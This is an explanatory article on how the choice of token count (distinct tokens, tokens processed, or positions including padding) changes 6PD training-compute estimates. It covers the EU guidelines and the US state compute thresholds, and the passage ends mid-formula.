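# Token definitions in reported AI training compute

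## How a token count becomes a compute figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers and regulators measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The largest language models, the systems behind chatbots, take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a one followed by 25 zeros. The figure roughly tracks both what a model can do and what it cost to make, so the European Union and several American states use it to decide which developers must meet extra safety duties.

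Researchers rarely count training operations directly. They usually estimate them by multiplying the model's parameter count by the number of training tokens, and then by six, a formula written as 6PD or 6ND. A finished model has a definite number of parameters, but "number of tokens" can refer to several quantities, and for a single training run one of them may be several times larger than another.

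### Tokens, steps and passes

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained their models on 20.3 million web documents containing about 16.2 billion words. The tokenizer turned these into 22.9 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 per word. Models that handle images or audio also use tokens, each standing for a patch of an image or a slice of sound.

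A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it receives sequences of text and, at each token, predicts the next one. The training software measures how far off the predictions were, which is called the loss, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. It groups many sequences into a batch and makes one adjustment, called a training step, based on the combined errors from the whole batch. Once the software has used all the training data one time, it has completed one pass, which many papers call an epoch, and it can start again from the beginning.

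In the standard schedule of Kaplan and colleagues, each batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, and a run lasted 250,000 steps, for a total of about 131 billion tokens. The dataset held only 22.9 billion tokens, some of which the researchers kept back for testing, so a full-length run on all the training data went over it nearly six times.

There are therefore two correct counts of the tokens such a model trained on. The number of distinct tokens, about 22 billion, counts each token in the data once, however often the model trains on it. The number of tokens processed, about 131 billion, counts every token again on each pass. "Distinct" refers to places in the data, not vocabulary entries. The tokenizer in this case had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but if the word "the" occurs a million times in the documents, all million occurrences count as distinct tokens.

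The sequences in a batch normally need to be the same length, so the software may pad short texts with meaningless tokens. A third count, positions processed, is the number of tokens processed plus any padding that also went through the model.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The factor of six comes from the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the work. Take one layer of a model with *a* inputs and *b* outputs. Every input connects to every output, and each connection has its own parameter, or weight, so the layer has *a* × *b* weights. To compute one output for one token, the chip multiplies each of the *a* inputs by its weight and adds up the products:

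output_j = w_j1 × input_1 + w_j2 × input_2 + … + w_ja × input_a

Computing one output from *a* inputs takes *a* multiplications and about *a* additions. Computing all *b* outputs therefore takes about 2 × *a* × *b* operations, or two for each weight. This is the forward computation, which produces the prediction. Many chips fuse the multiplication and the addition into one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the research group's public database of AI models, counts the fused instruction as two FLOP because chip makers usually do so when they state their chips' speed.

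Training also needs a backward computation, to find out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The software starts at the last layer and works towards the first. When it reaches a given layer it already has, for each output, a number *g* that expresses how sensitive the loss is to that output. It then has two jobs to do:

- For the weights, it multiplies each *g* by each input and adds the product to a running total for the batch. That costs one multiplication and one addition per weight.
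- For the layer below, it works out how sensitive the loss is to each input, by multiplying the *g* values by the weights and summing. That again costs one multiplication and one addition per weight.

The backward computation thus takes four operations per weight, twice as many as the forward one. Two plus four makes six, and if a model has P parameters and D tokens go through it in training, then

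training compute ≈ 6 × P × D.

Adjusting the parameters also takes computation, but the software does it only once per step. With batches of 524,288 tokens, each parameter takes part in more than three million operations between adjustments, so the few operations needed for each adjustment are negligible.

The formula is a simplification that holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters from P. These parameters form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, mostly by lookup. They also omitted the part of the attention compute that grows with the length of the text, which was small in their models.

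The derivation also affects which tokens belong in D. Each weight performs six operations for every occupied position in the batch, whatever the token there. A token's sixth pass through the model takes as much computation as its first, and padding takes the same amount unless the software skips it. An estimate of the operations the chips actually ran must therefore use the number of tokens that went through the model, which equals the dataset's size only by coincidence.

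### What D originally stood for

Kaplan and colleagues did not write their compute formula with a D at all. They wrote

C ≈ 6NBS,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters, B the batch size and S the number of steps. Batch size times steps is the amount of data that passes through the model, repeats included. For that amount they even had a separate letter, E, the number of examples processed. They used D for something else, "the dataset size in tokens".

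If training makes exactly one pass over the data, batch size times steps equals the size of the dataset, so 6NBS equals 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues used this to work out how much data a compute-efficient run would need. They divided compute by 6N to get D, and stated the condition that training never reuses data. 6ND has since become the familiar form, and it is easy to quote without that condition.

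In the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, D meant dataset size, but the compute formula used tokens processed. A developer who trains for several passes and puts the dataset size into 6PD is following the paper's definition of D but will get a different result from its formula for C. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest trained in the paper, the standard schedule comes to about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP if tokens are counted as batch size times steps. Counting only distinct tokens gives about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

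In the most extreme of their experiments with little data, they cut the dataset by a factor of 1,024, to around 20 million tokens, so one pass took only 40 steps. Every further 40 steps added another full pass of computation but no new distinct tokens.

Later practice has mostly continued to count the tokens processed. Epoch AI's formula multiplies six by the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the number of passes over them. Its worked example is the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The paper reports batches of 25,000 tokens and 300,000 steps, so 7.5 billion tokens processed. Epoch AI puts the forward computation at 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token, triples it to include the backward computation, and multiplies by the tokens processed to get about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The calculation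 does not use the size of the dataset. Research on how best to spend a compute budget has also returned to the older form. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it, with batch size and number of steps as separate terms for training data.

### The laws that depend on the figure

An error by a factor of four or six matters more when a legal duty begins at a particular number of operations than it does in a research paper.

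The European Union's AI Act has the best-known threshold of this kind. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains that Article 51(2) covers general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. If the cumulative computation used to train such a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

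The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. They also contain rules on what to count. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission has said they will guide its enforcement. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

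Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability, which is what worries them. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between the two is imperfect and weakening, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training. They defend the measure largely on practical grounds. Compute correlates with capability and with cost, so a threshold falls mainly on the developers with the most resources. Outsiders can in principle verify it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. The ability to estimate compute in advance also explains much of the appeal of 6PD, since a planned model already has a parameter count and a token budget, whereas an estimate from hardware records is possible only after the chips have run.

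California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. California's SB 53, the older law, was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Most of the obligations apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million, who must, among other things, publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. The operations count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

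Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The changes brought the law close to California's, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that a new state office had opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general had set up an enforcement team. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

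Neither California's nor New York's definition of a frontier model specifies how to count training compute. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model by the "quantity of computing power" used to train it. That quantity must include the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs) and other material modifications. The definition doesn't specify how a developer should calculate the compute for each stage, and it doesn't mention tokens, passes or padding.

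Both states have some means of closing this gap. New York's new office may adopt rules to implement the act. In California, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model. For now, a developer near the compute threshold calculates its own training compute. In New York it need not publish the result, because the reports the act requires on each new model cover items such as release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not training compute.

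### One run, three counts

A hypothetical run shows how much the compute figure can vary with the token count used. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters, making 4 passes over 4 trillion distinct tokens, so the model processes 16 trillion tokens. If padding fills 8% of all positions, those tokens fill the other 92%, and the total number of positions processed is 16 trillion divided by 0.92, or about 17.4 trillion. Using each of these three counts as D in 6PD gives the following.

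| What the developer counts as D | Size of D | 6 × P × D |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tokens processed | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Positions processed | about 17.4 trillion | about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP |

The model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations only if its compute is calculated from positions processed. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens or positions. The count of tokens processed is 4% below that figure, and the count of positions processed is 4% above it.

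A margin of 4% is too small to rely on, because the formula is rounded and even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction. The gap between distinct tokens and positions processed is a factor of 4.3, which is larger than that allowance. The developer in the example has exact figures for all three quantities, so this gap comes from the choice among them rather than from missing information.

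In this example, the three counts fall on both sides of the European threshold because the model has 100 billion parameters. The same problem can occur at other sizes, because compute rises in proportion to parameters and the legal thresholds are all powers of ten. With the same data and 1 billion parameters, the counts would fall on both sides of 10^23 FLOP. With a trillion parameters, they would fall on both sides of 10^26, since distinct tokens would give 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and positions processed 1.04 × 10^26.

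All the figures in the table describe the same run, on the same chips, ending in the same model. Counting distinct tokens instead of positions processed lowers the estimate by 8 × 10^24 FLOP but doesn't change how many operations the chips performed. Other ways of reaching a smaller number do reduce computation. Making two passes instead of four would halve both the tokens processed and the computation. Joining short texts together to fill empty slots would remove the padding and the operations spent on it. A regulator could not tell these cases apart from the reported number alone. The question for any narrower definition of a token is therefore whether the computation shrinks when the count does.

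## What the European Commission's guidelines count

The European Commission counts a token every time it goes through the model in training. The Commission has never stated this as a rule about tokens, but it follows from the technical annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which tells providers (the companies and other bodies that put models on the market) how to estimate training compute.

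### Compute that updates the parameters

The annex gives two definitions of training compute, both based on operations rather than data. The narrower one covers all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It applies to models that do not pose a systemic risk, and so to the 10^23 FLOP figure used to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The wider definition applies when a provider checks its model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The provider should, as a general rule, include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and must include all compute that went directly into parameter updates.

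Repeated tokens meet both definitions because each use of a token contributes to another parameter update. The model may learn less from the sixth use than from the first, but the Commission sets no minimum for how much an update must improve the model.

The wider definition also includes some text on which the model never trains. Many developers use one model to write training material for another, and the Commission counts the computation used to write it unless the material is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 for training, it must count the computation for all 100. This can exceed the computation used for the training itself. Suppose each sample is 1,000 tokens long and both models have P parameters. Generating text takes only the forward computation, about two operations per parameter per token, so the 100 samples take about 200,000 × P operations.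 Training once on the 10 chosen samples takes six operations per parameter for each of 10,000 tokens, or 60,000 × P.

The Commission also lists compute that providers need not include, such as tests of the finished model, exploratory research whose only product is what the staff learned from it, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. The recomputation of activations is also on the list, and is the item closest to the question of repeated tokens. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward computation, which the backward computation needs. To save memory, the software can discard some of them and recalculate them later. The chips then process the same token twice for a single parameter update, whereas a second pass over the data leads to a second update.

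### From operations to tokens

For models that learn through forward and backward computations, which today means essentially all general-purpose models, the annex contains this formula:

C = number of forward passes made during training × number of operations per full pass.

A "full pass" here is one forward and one backward computation, not a pass over the whole dataset. The formula works like the 6NBS of Kaplan and colleagues, which multiplies the operations for one batch by the number of steps. Dataset size is not an input, so a run twice as long on the same data counts as twice the compute.

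For "some dense large language models", the Commission allows compute to be approximated as 6PD, where D is the "total number of training tokens used for training". On its own, that phrase could mean either the number of tokens in the dataset or the number processed during training. If a developer makes four passes over 4 trillion tokens, D could be 4 trillion or 16 trillion. The annex cites the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues here, and in that paper D stood for the size of the dataset. But the Commission offers 6PD as an approximation of its general formula, and for a run with several passes the two agree only if D is the number of tokens processed.

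The Commission seems to have misstated when a model is "large" enough for the shortcut. 6PD leaves out the attention compute that grows with the length of the text, so it works only where that part is small. According to a footnote in the annex, this holds if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens. For an input of 131,000 tokens, that threshold is only about 11,000 parameters, which every language model in use exceeds many thousands of times over. Kaplan and colleagues had applied the one-twelfth rule to a model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

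The omission has usually been small. Erben and colleagues checked it for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of its training on sequences of 131,000. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. A model trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

### Model G

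The clearest evidence that repeats count is a worked example. At the end of the annex the Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models, and describes the seventh, Model G, as a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 passes. The calculation runs as follows:

- 61 billion distinct tokens × 164 passes ≈ 10 trillion tokens processed
- 6 × 2.6 × 10^9 parameters × 10^13 tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

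The annex gives the result as 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, although the product is 1.56 × 10^23. Both figures exceed the 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model. If D counted only distinct tokens, the formula would give 6 × 2.6 × 10^9 × 61 × 10^9, or about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the criterion.

The Commission also uses Model G to justify setting the criterion at 10^23 FLOP. The eight estimates are meant to show how much compute developers typically use for models of around a billion parameters. Model G's estimate of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP is within the range of the other seven, which runs from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. If only distinct tokens were counted, its estimate would be almost 80 times smaller than the lowest of the others and would be poor evidence for the criterion.

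The figures match those of Meena, a Google chatbot trained on social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives 2.6 billion parameters, 61 billion tokens and 164 passes, or about 10 trillion tokens "including repeated ones". However, the Commission describes Model G as a decoder, a single network that predicts each next token, while Meena has one part that takes in the conversation so far and another that produces the reply. In such a design, most tokens go through only one part, so multiplying all the parameters by all the tokens overestimates the compute. The two counts still differ by a factor of 164, because both use the same number of parameters.

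The 10 trillion may also include padding. Meena trained on 2,048 processor cores, each holding 8 examples of at most 256 tokens, so each step had room for about 4.2 million tokens. A step took about a second, and *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* gives the training speed as over 4 million tokens per second. Conversations vary in length, so a speed this close to the maximum suggests that the developers either packed several short examples into each sequence or counted every slot, including padding. The paper does not mention packing. If they counted every slot, the Commission's only example of repeated data uses a count of positions processed, probably unintentionally.

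Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the threshold by the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, measured in floating-point operations, and does not refer to the amount of data. A provider that preferred to count distinct tokens would therefore have to explain why operations that its chips performed, and that changed its model, were not computation used for training. It would still have to do so if it objected that Model G is an illustration in a non-binding document and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

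### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". The annex describes an architecture-based estimate, of which 6PD is the simplest form, and a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved (the utilisation). The Commission does not specify whether utilisation should cover only the operations the model requires or all the operations the chips ran. With either method, providers should document their assumptions, estimation method and uncertainties.

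The 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so it is lopsided relative to the true one. If a provider reports R, the true compute may be anywhere from 0.7 × R to 1.3 × R. This means a provider may report as little as 77% of the true figure (1/1.3) or as much as 143% (1/0.7). A run that took 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be reported as 9.9 × 10^24, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and still be within the margin.

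An estimate of compute based on distinct tokens falls outside the 30% margin when a run makes several full passes over its data. After two passes, the true compute is double the estimate, so the error is 100% of the reported figure. For the hypothetical four-pass run above, it is 300%. The estimate stays within the margin only if the tokens processed are no more than 1.3 times the distinct tokens, for example when a developer makes one full pass and then repeats at most 30% of the data once.

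If a provider reports tokens processed when it should report positions processed, and the estimate has no other errors, it stays within the 30% margin until padding fills about 23% of all positions. The hypothetical run has 8% padding, so the two counts differ by much less than 30% and both are accurate enough for the Commission, but only the count of positions processed puts the model above the threshold.

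The Commission probably did not mean the margin to serve this purpose. It justified the 30% by the difficulty of getting precise estimates, for instance before training has finished. A provider that has measured its padding exactly does not have that difficulty, but it lacks a definition that settles whether padding counts. The duty to document assumptions is the better safeguard, because a provider that leaves padding out should have a record of that choice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, providers' technical documentation must cover computational resources, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask to see it. The public has no access to this documentation.

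### How the April 2025 draft differed

Three months before the final version, the Commission consulted on a draft, published as the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. The draft worded the general formula as the final version does, but much of the text around it later changed.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
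| D in 6PD | Training examples; for text, one example is one token | Training tokens |
| P in 6PD | Parameters active in each forward computation | All parameters, with the formula limited to some dense language models |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are presumed valid | Estimate accurate to within 30% overall |
| Criterion for general-purpose models | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
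| Worked examples | Four, none described as using repeated data | Eight, including Model G |

In the draft, the AI Office equated an "example" with a token only "where the training data is text", and gave no equivalent for other data. For a model trained on pictures, an example might be a whole picture or one of the hundreds of patches the software cuts it into. A provider that counted whole pictures would have calculated a compute figure hundreds of times too low. The final annex uses tokens instead and limits the shortcut to language models. In the main part of the guidelines, the Commission still describes compute as combining the number of parameters with the number of "training examples".

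Model G is new in the final version. Of the draft's four models, one was an image generator, and the AI Office estimated another's compute from chip hours alone. For the other two, it gave the number of training tokens without indicating whether any were repeats. The draft's general formula implied that repeats count, but none of its examples confirmed this.

The 5% tolerance applied to each approximation separately, so a provider could in principle have combined several that were each just under the limit, whereas the 30% tolerance covers the estimate as a whole. According to Erben and colleagues, the attention compute that 6PD omits came to about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. A provider that made a single omission of that size would have lost the benefit of the presumption under the 5% limit, as would one that left out padding that fills 8% of positions. Under the final text, a provider could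 do both and remain within the margin.

### Padding, images, audio and video

The guidelines contain no rule on padding, and their principles support different answers. Under the general formula, a provider multiplies the number of forward computations by the operations in each, and a forward computation on a padded batch includes the operations on the padding. This favours counting every position processed. But the Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the model learns nothing from padding. The list of exclusions doesn't mention padding, although the Commission presents its items as examples and expects the list to change. Erben and colleagues define D as "training tokens processed" in their annex but label it "training examples" in the main text, so their study doesn't settle the question. It also doesn't represent the Commission's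 position.

For images, audio and video, the guidelines do not even name a unit. The gap matters because the 10^23 criterion applies to models that generate speech, or that turn text into images or video, as well as to those that generate text. Their providers have to estimate compute too. The annex has one such case, Model B, an image generator with a billion parameters, and there the Commission avoided the problem by working from the hardware. The model's documentation reports 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

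7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

This calculation doesn't require a definition of an image token. A provider can also do it before training, since the Commission accepts expected chip numbers and running times. But the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. In the draft, the AI Office assumed 56% for what appears to be the same model and reached 1.2 × 10^23.

A provider that prefers to estimate compute from the architecture must choose its own unit. This is hardest for language models that also take in pictures or sound. In many of them, a separate network called an encoder first processes the picture or recording, then passes a smaller number of tokens to the language model. Multiplying the language model's parameters by the tokens it receives leaves out the encoder's compute. The general formula would include that compute wherever the encoder is also being trained,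 because it contributes to parameter updates. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend adding up the compute of all components that developers train together. They ask providers to record sequence lengths and token counts for text and "similar information for other modalities", but don't specify what that information should be.

### Guidance since July 2025

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025, both in the document and on its download page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note from July 2026, dates their publication to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. The 2026 dates are most likely mistakes rather than signs of a revised version, because the download page lists no later edition and the note describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text.

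In its later FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission repeats both compute thresholds but does not explain how to count tokens, repeats or padding. The AI Office has since released a longer FAQ on general-purpose models. CADE's summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, lists compute thresholds, modified models, open-source releases, energy use and incident reports among the subjects covered, but does not mention token counts. The Commission also describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review", but moving it would only change which models are close enough to it for the choice of count to matter.

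The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the AI Office discusses a provider's practices with it directly. The Commission's preference did not change when its power to impose fines began in August 2026. A provider near the threshold could use such a dialogue to ask privately whether its padding counts, but other providers would not necessarily learn the answer.

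## Counting all operations or only those that improve the model

The European Commission's guidelines support two answers on padding because they combine two ideas of what a compute figure should measure: how much work the chips did, and how much work went into making the model more capable. These amounts differ whenever chips do work that has no effect on the finished model. An academic paper and an industry body have each developed one of these ideas into a set of accounting rules.

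### The case for counting everything

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count all the compute a project uses, even multiplications by zero, which are common in training. A technique called dropout sets a random selection of the model's intermediate values to zero at each step so that the model doesn't come to depend on any one of them. In a sparse model, many of the weights are zero. Unless the chip or software skips the zeros, multiplying by them takes as much work as multiplying by any other number. Casper and colleagues would count that work because every exemption gives developers a way to game the total.

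Developers can game a compute rule most easily when nobody can check their figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute rules in the European Union and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. If some operations are exempt, the developer must sort its operations into those that count and those that don't, and the regulator must check the sorting as well as the total.

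If padding were exempt from the compute count, a developer could bring a model under a regulatory threshold by falsely labelling a small share of its tokens as padding. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 17.4 trillion tokens, none of them padding. The compute is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold for systemic risk. Labelling 5% of the tokens as padding would lower the reported figure to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If padding counted, the false label would not change the figure.

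Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind open resources that existed before the project, and activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society. The safety exemption depends on the developer's purpose, which is harder to check than whether a number was zero. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it better at following ordinary ones. They also call for itemised reports, which could at least show a regulator how much compute each exemption removed.

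### The case for counting only useful work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose early members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, bases its approach on the reason for regulating compute. Its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute describes compute as a stand-in for capability until better measures exist. Counting operations that can't affect capability would make the figure less accurate for that purpose, so the Forum excludes the recomputation of activations to save memory. Recomputation replaces information that the software could have stored, and it doesn't make the model more capable.

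Two hypothetical developers train the same model on the same data in the same order. The first has enough memory to store every activation, and its chips perform about six operations per parameter per token. The second recomputes every activation, which repeats the forward computation and brings the total to about eight. Both end up with the same model, but under a rule that counts all operations, the second developer would report a third more compute and might face legal duties that the first does not. A measure of capability should be the same for both models.

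The Forum recommends treating all numerical operations equally, whatever their precision, because it considers their total number the main driver of capability. It doesn't weight operations by how much they improve the model. Epoch AI disputed that kind of equal treatment in a 2025 post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. The post's main example is o1-high, an OpenAI model that was probably built on GPT-4o and that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training, and argues that using the same amount for more initial training would have achieved almost nothing. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer when it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect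 of training.

A figure that tracked capability closely would therefore have to weight some operations much more than others, and nobody knows what the weights should be. The workable version of the capability rule is to count in full any operation that could have improved the model.

### Two kinds of utilisation

Engineers draw a similar distinction when they measure how efficiently a training run uses its chips. The paper on PaLM, a Google language model, by Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) popularised a measure called model FLOPs utilisation. Korthikanti and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, follow that paper in defining two measures:

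- **Model FLOPs utilisation** takes the operations that one forward and one backward computation require, regardless of the hardware or the way the software carries them out. It divides them by the time taken and by the chips' peak speed.
- **Hardware FLOPs utilisation** takes the operations the chips actually performed, including any recomputation, and divides them in the same way.

For a model with a trillion parameters, Korthikanti and colleagues report 56.3% on the first measure and 57.0% on the second. The figures are close because their method recomputes only selected activations. The difference is much larger when all activations are recomputed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run whose software reported a model utilisation of 26%, while counters built into the chips indicated 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation, and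 its figure rose to 33% once engineers included it.

A hardware-based estimate of training compute also depends on which measure is used. Hardware utilisation gives roughly all the operations the chips ran, while model utilisation gives only the required ones. In the run above, using 33% instead of 26% would raise the estimate by 27%.

Model utilisation also depends on a token count. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the formula as

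model utilisation = tokens per second × required operations per token ÷ peak operations per second.

Multiplying this utilization by peak speed and running time cancels the peak speed and leaves total tokens × required operations per token, which is approximately 6PD for a dense model. The hardware-based estimate is therefore not independent of the architecture-based one, because it reduces to the same formula with the same D. D normally includes repeated tokens, because tokens per second counts tokens on every pass over the data. Whether D includes padding depends on whether the software counts padding when it measures speed.

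The European Commission's hardware formula uses the term "GPU utilisation", which in many monitoring tools means the share of time a chip is busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* points out that GPU utilisation can stay high while model utilisation falls, because the chip is waiting for data from memory. A provider that put such a reading into the formula could overestimate its compute several times over.

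### Are the Forum's exclusions loopholes?

Casper and colleagues object to several of the Forum's recommendations, including the exclusion of recomputation and of discarded versions of a model. They also object to letting the method of calculation depend on context, and to counting parts as a single model only if they were trained together. They worry that developers could use such rules to report less compute than a project used. For example, a developer might split a powerful system into separately trained models that each stay below the threshold.

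The Forum has a good reply for recomputation. The formula 6PD excludes it, so a developer that uses the formula doesn't have to classify any operations or persuade anyone that they were unnecessary. Including recomputation would require knowing how much memory the developer had and how its software used it. The possible abuse is also limited, because recomputation normally repeats at most one forward computation per update. Even when the software recomputes everything, recomputation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations run. If a developer working from hardware records attributed half of its operations to recomputation, that claim would be easy to challenge.

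Discarded versions are different because their number has no natural limit. Suppose a developer completes 90% of a run, trains five versions through the last 10%, and keeps the best. The Forum would count 100% of a normal run's compute, while Casper and colleagues would count 140%. The Forum excludes the discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. But the developer used them to decide which version to keep, and that version is probably better than a single attempt would have been. Applying the capability rule consistently therefore seems to require counting at least some of their compute.

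The Commission follows the Forum on recomputation but only partly on discarded work. It counts rejected synthetic samples and exempts exploratory research. The guidelines don't mention five competing versions of a model, which fall somewhere between the two.

### What each rule implies for tokens

Neither Casper and colleagues nor the Forum discusses repeated tokens or padding. The table applies their reasoning and the Commission's general formula to these and two other cases. The entries are inferences, though the Commission's example of Model G confirms that it counts repeated tokens.

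| Case | Count everything | Count only useful work | Commission's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | Count it on every pass | Count it on every pass that could improve the model | Count it on every pass |
| Padding slot | Count it if the chips process it | Leave it out | Count it if the chips process it |
| Unscored token | Count it | Count it if a scored token draws on it | Count it |
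| Image patches merged before the language model | Count the encoder's work on all patches and the language model's work on the merged tokens | The same, if the encoder's output is used in training | The same, if the encoder is trained too |

Neither rule supports counting only distinct tokens, because every pass over repeated tokens takes the full computation and leads to new updates. The capability rule could exclude a repeat only if the developer discarded its effect. For example, *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026), which compares ways of feeding text to a model, multiplies the compute for one pass by the number of passes up to the version with the best validation score, and so leaves out any later passes. Casper and colleagues' approach would include them.

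The rules give opposite answers for padding. Software normally prevents real tokens from drawing on padding and leaves predictions at padding positions out of the loss. In the backward computation, the gradient at every padding position is then zero, so the chips multiply by zeros and add nothing to the weight updates. Casper and colleagues already count multiplications by zero from dropout and sparsity, so to be consistent they would also count padding. The Forum's argument for excluding recomputation applies equally to padding, which makes batches easier to process but adds no capability. Erben and colleagues, who build on the Forum's brief, would let developers exclude operations whose outputs are never used to compute an update, which includes padding.

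Someone who thinks padding counts might still accept leaving out a small amount of it. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, which would cover omitting padding that fills 4% of positions but not 8%.

**Unscored tokens** are easy to confuse with padding, since neither adds a term of its own to the loss. When a developer trains a chatbot on example conversations, the software often computes the loss only on the answers, not on the users' questions. But the model uses the question to predict the answer, through a mechanism called attention, so errors in predicting the answer produce updates that depend on how the model processed the question. Some of the last layer's calculations for the question have no effect, but they are a small share of the total in a model with dozens of layers. The capability rule would exclude an unscored token entirely only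 if no scored token could use it, for example if it came after the last scored token in the sequence.

By this reasoning, D cannot be the number of scored tokens. If a conversation has a 900-token question and a 100-token answer, counting only the 100 scored tokens would give a tenth of the compute that counting all 1,000 would, even though almost all the work on the question contributed to the update.

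**Merged image patches.** Many models combine neighbouring patches after the encoder, so that the language model receives fewer tokens. With V patches and a merge factor of m, and with both networks in training, the compute is approximately

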